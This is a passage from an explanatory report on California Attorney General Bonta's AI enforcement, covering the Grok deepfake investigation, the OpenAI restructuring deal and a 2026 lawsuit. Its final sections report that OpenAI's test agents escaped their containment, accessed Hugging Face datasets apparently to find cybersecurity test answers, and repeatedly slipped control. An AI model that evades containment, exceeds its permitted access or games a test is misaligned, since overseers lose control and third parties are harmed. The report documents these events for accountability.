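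Chatbots raised a different problem, because the software itself produces the words a child reads. In 2025 Bonta joined dozens of other attorneys general in a letter asking companies such as Meta why their chatbots could have sexual conversations with minors. He also endorsed AB 1064, a bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, CalMatters (2026) reported. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably discuss self-harm or engage in sexually explicit talk. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, fearing that its broad standard might amount to a ban on minors using chatbots at all. That was a fair concern, given how hard it is for a developer to rule out any particular output. He signed a narrower bill, SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for handling talk of suicide and to remind young users that they are talking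 to a machine.

In November 2026, Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general in opposing Character.AI's plan to auction its platform, where users talk to invented characters, along with users' private chats. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The attorneys general objected that the plan had no safeguards for the people whose conversations were for sale. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced their opposition a week before the auction date of 1 December.

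### The xAI investigation

The office's first major confrontation with an AI developer over its model's output began in January 2026. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had gained new image-editing features on the social network X the month before. Users had Grok "undress" women and children in ordinary photographs from the internet or place them in sexual scenes. xAI had advertised a "spicy mode" for explicit content. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) cited an analysis of 20,000 Grok images made between Christmas and New Year's. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and some of those people appeared to be children.

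Bonta announced an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. Such a letter is a formal demand to stop that is not legally binding by itself but can precede a lawsuit. He gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem. The letter relied on criminal laws against child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images, on the Unfair Competition Law, and on the state's civil law against sexual deepfakes.

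Another Bauer-Kahan bill, AB 621, strengthened the deepfake law and took effect two weeks before the letter. It allows public prosecutors to sue companies that "recklessly aid and abet" the distribution of such images, without proving that any particular victim was harmed. CalMatters reported a penalty of $25,000 per violation for websites that fail to comply within 30 days, ten times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law.

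Even so, the law may not cover everything Grok did. Sam Dordulian, a lawyer who represents deepfake victims, told CalMatters that existing laws apply only when someone distributes an image, so making one and keeping it may be legal. Grok's public replies on X were clearly distributed, but an image of an adult that a user made in private and never shared would be a harder case. The gap is smaller for images of children, because two 2024 laws made it a crime to possess AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

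xAI did not address CalMatters' questions about the investigation. Late on 14 January it said that it had restricted image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026). It had earlier limited the feature to paying subscribers. The company also said it would block sexualized images of real people wherever they are illegal. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

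A month later Bonta was still trying to confirm that the conduct had stopped. In a 17 February interview published in Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), he said that xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers generate some sexualized content. He added that changing course would not excuse what the company had already done. In April, Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported that the restrictions appeared to have slowed the flow of images without stopping it, and that California's investigation was continuing.

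Virginia and Oregon went to court first, suing several Musk companies on 23 November under their own consumer protection laws. Virginia said Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such material had no place on its services and that people who try to create it should be prosecuted.

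A central question in any case against xAI will probably be whether the maker of an image is the person who requests it or the company whose model generates it. Federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The case for that protection is weaker when the company's own software produced the image, though courts have not settled the question. Barmann (2026) wrote in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that California had given no update since January. He overlooked Bonta's February interview, but the investigation still had no public result ten months after the cease-and-desist letter.

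### An AI oversight program

Bonta also told Reuters in February that he was "beefing up" his staff's expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program." State Senator Jerry McNerney had already proposed a similar program in SB 69, which would have required the Attorney General to set up an AI team, recruit or train technical and legal staff, and consult universities and civil rights groups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) explained that legislators kept giving the Attorney General new AI laws to enforce, and that applying them would take specialized knowledge. Nobody had registered opposition to the bill.

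On 29 August 2025 the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which weighs what bills will cost, held the bill back anyway. Reuters wrote in February 2026 that legislators were considering a bill, probably SB 69, to require such a program, but CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025) lists no action after August 2025. The bill died when the two-year session ended.

Bonta did not need SB 69 to hire experts, but without the bill a successor could close the program, and the office does not have to give the Legislature the annual public report that the bill would have required from July 2027. No figures for the program's staff or budget appear to be public, so its size is unclear. The office's AI work has grown. Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 and sued the company in November. In September, he told a conference held by the entertainment news site TheWrap (2026) that AI was "a top priority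 for our office."

### Congress and the states

Congress will partly determine how much of this work the states can continue. Bonta told Reuters that Congress should not have sole authority over AI, because it had been deadlocked on AI and data protection. Privacy law supports his point, since California passed its law in 2018 and Congress had still not passed a general equivalent.

In May 2026, Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general in opposing the KIDS Act, a federal bill that would override many state laws on children's online safety, including rules for chatbots. In June, he led a coalition of 18 attorneys general and state agencies in opposing another bill, the SECURE Data Act. According to the California Attorney General's Office, that bill would eliminate state protections including the right to refuse data sales through a universal browser signal, the right at issue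 in the Sephora case.

Supporters of a single federal rule point to the cost of complying with many different state rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, estimated in 2022 that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. President Trump made a similar case about AI in a December 2025 executive order, arguing that 50 different sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, which cannot afford large legal departments, and that some states in effect regulate beyond their borders. A company that can't easily build a separate product for California may have to follow California's rules nationwide, even though voters in other states had no say in them. The order directed the US Justice Department to challenge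 state AI laws in court, but also said that the national law the administration would propose should not override state child-safety protections.

The $1 trillion figure assumes that all 50 states pass laws and that the differences among them are expensive, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The complaint is still reasonable, and Bonta's "floor, not a ceiling" argument does not resolve it, because companies would face different rules above the floor in every state. His case is stronger against the bills now before Congress. A uniform rule weaker than California's would lower companies' costs partly by taking away rights Californians already have, and if Congress then deadlocked again, the states could not fix it.

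## OpenAI: from supervising a charity to suing the company, 2024 to 2026

Bonta had a say in how OpenAI organized itself because its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. The nonprofit pledged all its assets to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

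OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, so that state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's charity supervision law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco.

### The first plan and the revised one

In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power and staff. Investors could earn only up to a fixed cap, any profit above it belonged to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board ran the business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that arrangement by transferring the business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would run charitable programs in areas such as health care and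 education. It would have only a minority shareholder's powers over the company, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which a former OpenAI employee wrote with lawyers and AI safety advocates.

Control of OpenAI was among the charity's most valuable assets, which made a charity supervisor's job difficult. If the nonprofit gave up control, it should receive a fair price, but no amount of money may be enough to replace control for a charity whose purpose is to make sure AGI turns out well.

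Bonta later said that by October 2025 his office had been investigating OpenAI for a year and a half, so the investigation must have begun around spring 2024, well before the December announcement. The Markup (2025) reported in January that his office had asked OpenAI how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit.

Two coalitions pressed Bonta to do more. Not For Private Gain wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge. Eyes On OpenAI, an alliance of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to hand its charitable assets to an independent organization. The alliance's model was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit, moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. A petition dated 9 April 2025 asked Bonta to block the restructuring, value the assets properly and distribute them to charities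 with no ties to OpenAI.

On 5 May OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI also mentioned its talks with the two offices when it explained the decision, so the talks probably influenced it.

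OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition ten days later in a 13-page letter to Bonta, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They made four main arguments:

- The nonprofit was not converting into a business or giving up control, so there was no sale to value and nothing to distribute.
- The nonprofit had not lost any charitable assets. In 2019 it had exchanged some of them for a stake in the subsidiary, at a price based on an independent valuation.
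- The health care cases of the 1990s relied on a statute about nonprofits that run health facilities, which does not apply to OpenAI.
- OpenAI needed a conventional share structure to compete. Many potential investors had declined to invest because of the existing one, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change.

The lawyers called it "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Their denial was correct in May, but the petitioners had written in April about the December plan, which would have ended that control. The letter also contains evidence for the critics. According to the letter, OpenAI had told investors in the 2019 subsidiary that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others the company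 affects, so the mission would lose its automatic priority even with the nonprofit in control.

The lawyers also accused OpenAI's critics of repeating arguments made by Elon Musk. Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, now owned a competitor, xAI, and was suing OpenAI. In April, Bonta's office had refused his request to sue on the state's behalf. Musk's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust his motives, but it does not affect whether the nonprofits were right.

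### Altman and children's safety

While the review continued, Bonta also talked to OpenAI about children's safety. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Bonta discussed the case and other reports of harm with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In an interview on 23 September, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the conversation and by steps the company had taken since the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

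Five weeks later, OpenAI signed an agreement with Bonta's office in which it promised to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others." The clause sets no standard or deadline, so Bonta would have trouble proving a breach unless OpenAI stopped taking such measures altogether.

### The memorandum of understanding

The agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is dated 27 October 2025. In return for OpenAI's commitments, Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization, the change that turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The main terms were:

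- **Board control.** The nonprofit's board alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- **Safety decisions.** On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- **Safety committee.** A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board.
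- **Meetings.** Senior managers of the corporation must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
- **Notice.** The nonprofit must tell Bonta at least 21 days before it agrees to a change in the corporation's control or mission, a cut in the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, or a move out of California. He can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense.
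- **Headquarters.** Both organizations stay in California.

Some of these terms have limits. The promise to stay in California is subject to the directors' duties and to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission, so the board could cite either as a reason to leave. The notice period gives Bonta time to go to court, but the memorandum does not expressly let him veto a change. However, he made his consent conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

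The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the corporation, a stake worth $130 billion. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger, at $135 billion. Bonta announced the deal on 28 October and promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI."

### Two readings of the deal

Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December plan, though still "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission." The group thought the nonprofit's power over safety decisions was the most important gain. It also welcomed the larger stake, since press reports in January had put the nonprofit's share at about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company. The corporation also had to adopt OpenAI's charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. But the group noted that this promise would be legally binding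 only if OpenAI put it in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, which it had not done.

The losses were also large. The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the cap, which could have been enormous if AGI were as valuable as OpenAI expects. In exchange, it got the right to extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this would tempt the nonprofit to favor speed over caution. The corporation's directors also no longer have to put the mission first, except on safety and security. For example, the company could lobby against a safety law because it would be expensive, even if the law served the mission.

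Eyes On OpenAI was much less satisfied, mainly because nearly the same people would sit on both boards. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the safety committee was meant to play a "pretty active role" under the deal, but that much would depend on who served on it. Musk's lawyer also rejected the deal.

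The overlap between the two boards is a serious weakness, because the nonprofit's main power is to replace the corporation's directors, and directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to remove themselves. The problem is smaller on safety, at least formally, because the rules require these directors to consider only the mission in both roles. The memorandum also required annual training for them and, within a year, a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, but neither measure makes that board independent.

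OpenAI met the first of these requirements on 9 September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the memorandum, two of the 11 directors were then independent. The review also faulted OpenAI over its safety committee's resources and stated that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. The memorandum contains no such requirement and gives the committee powers but no budget or employees, which may be a flaw in what Bonta negotiated.

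Both sides kept asking Bonta to act. In April 2026, OpenAI urged him and Jennings to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior." In May, the coalition Eyes On OpenAI wrote to him about Cerebras, a chip company that had signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI and whose shareholders included Altman and other OpenAI leaders. The coalition called this evidence of self-dealing and argued that California law required a special approval procedure, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. Owning shares in a supplier creates a conflict of interest, but whether anyone broke the law depends on what the directors disclosed and who approved the contract.

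### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. The models ran as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Agents escaped the test environment, which was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later complaint. The agents got into five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

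OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. In a report on 26 August, it acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to contain them and had compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's.

Other states acted publicly before California. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. Bonta's investigation became public in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start," according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico article. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September.

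### The lawsuit

On 16 November, less than two weeks after his re-election, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that talk of "rogue" AI is a distraction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it had not properly secured or watched.

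The state alleges that OpenAI leaves out or removes some safeguards when it trains and tests models. To learn the worst a model can do, a developer has to test it without the features that make it refuse, but this is reasonable only if the test environment is secure. The more serious allegations concern that environment. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were already getting out and misusing other people's systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

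The first of Bonta's two legal claims is under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI did not follow its own policies. To win on this point, the state would have to show that OpenAI's conduct differed from what it told the public.

The second claim is public nuisance, an activity or condition that interferes with something a whole community shares, such as clean air or a passable road. Public officials can ask a court to make whoever is responsible "abate" it, meaning remove the danger. The idea is old, but governments have extended it to modern products. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for the cost of removing lead paint from older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was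 harmful. Florida had already included a nuisance claim when it sued OpenAI in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, but that case was about ChatGPT, a product on sale, while California's concerns experiments on models the company had not released.

This claim looks harder to prove. The agents attacked particular organizations, and a court must decide whether those attacks interfered with a right of the general public. Bonta argues that any computer connected to the internet could be next, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. The state must also show that a danger still exists, since there is little to abate if OpenAI has fixed the problem. As evidence, it cites other incidents, including attacks on a foreign government's health databases and on OpenAI's own systems.

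According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the two figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of them. The total does not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, because a loss of control might include both an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website and one breaking into a database.

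Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His lawyers say the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, return any money it obtained improperly, and give up profits from the violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted only 80 incidents and penalized both defendants for each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court also counted each misleading statement. Even so, an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

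OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. It had also asked Governor Newsom to tighten the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits.

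The complaint about being singled out has some support. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If weak monitoring is common, OpenAI can argue that it met the standards of its industry. But a whole industry's standards can be too low, and the argument does not answer the deception claim, because OpenAI is responsible for its own promises whatever its competitors do. In his newsletter of 22 November, Bonta repeated that the company had "disregarded red flags," according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

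The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not the charity law that gave Bonta his role in the restructuring. He did not base the case on the memorandum, and the complaint's introduction does not mention it. The memorandum reserves both sides' rights in other litigation, so it did not prevent him from suing.

It would also have been an awkward basis for this case, because the safety committee's best-known power is to halt a release, and these models had not been released when they attacked Hugging Face. But the committee also oversees safety practices during development, which should include testing. If its members knew the test environment was weak and did nothing, Bonta could try to hold them to their duties as directors of a charity. He could also argue that OpenAI withheld details of incidents and so broke its promise to give his office "timely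 information about its operations," although that promise is tied to the regular meetings. Either claim would be a different case from the one he filed, and he would have to prove what the committee knew or what OpenAI owed his office.
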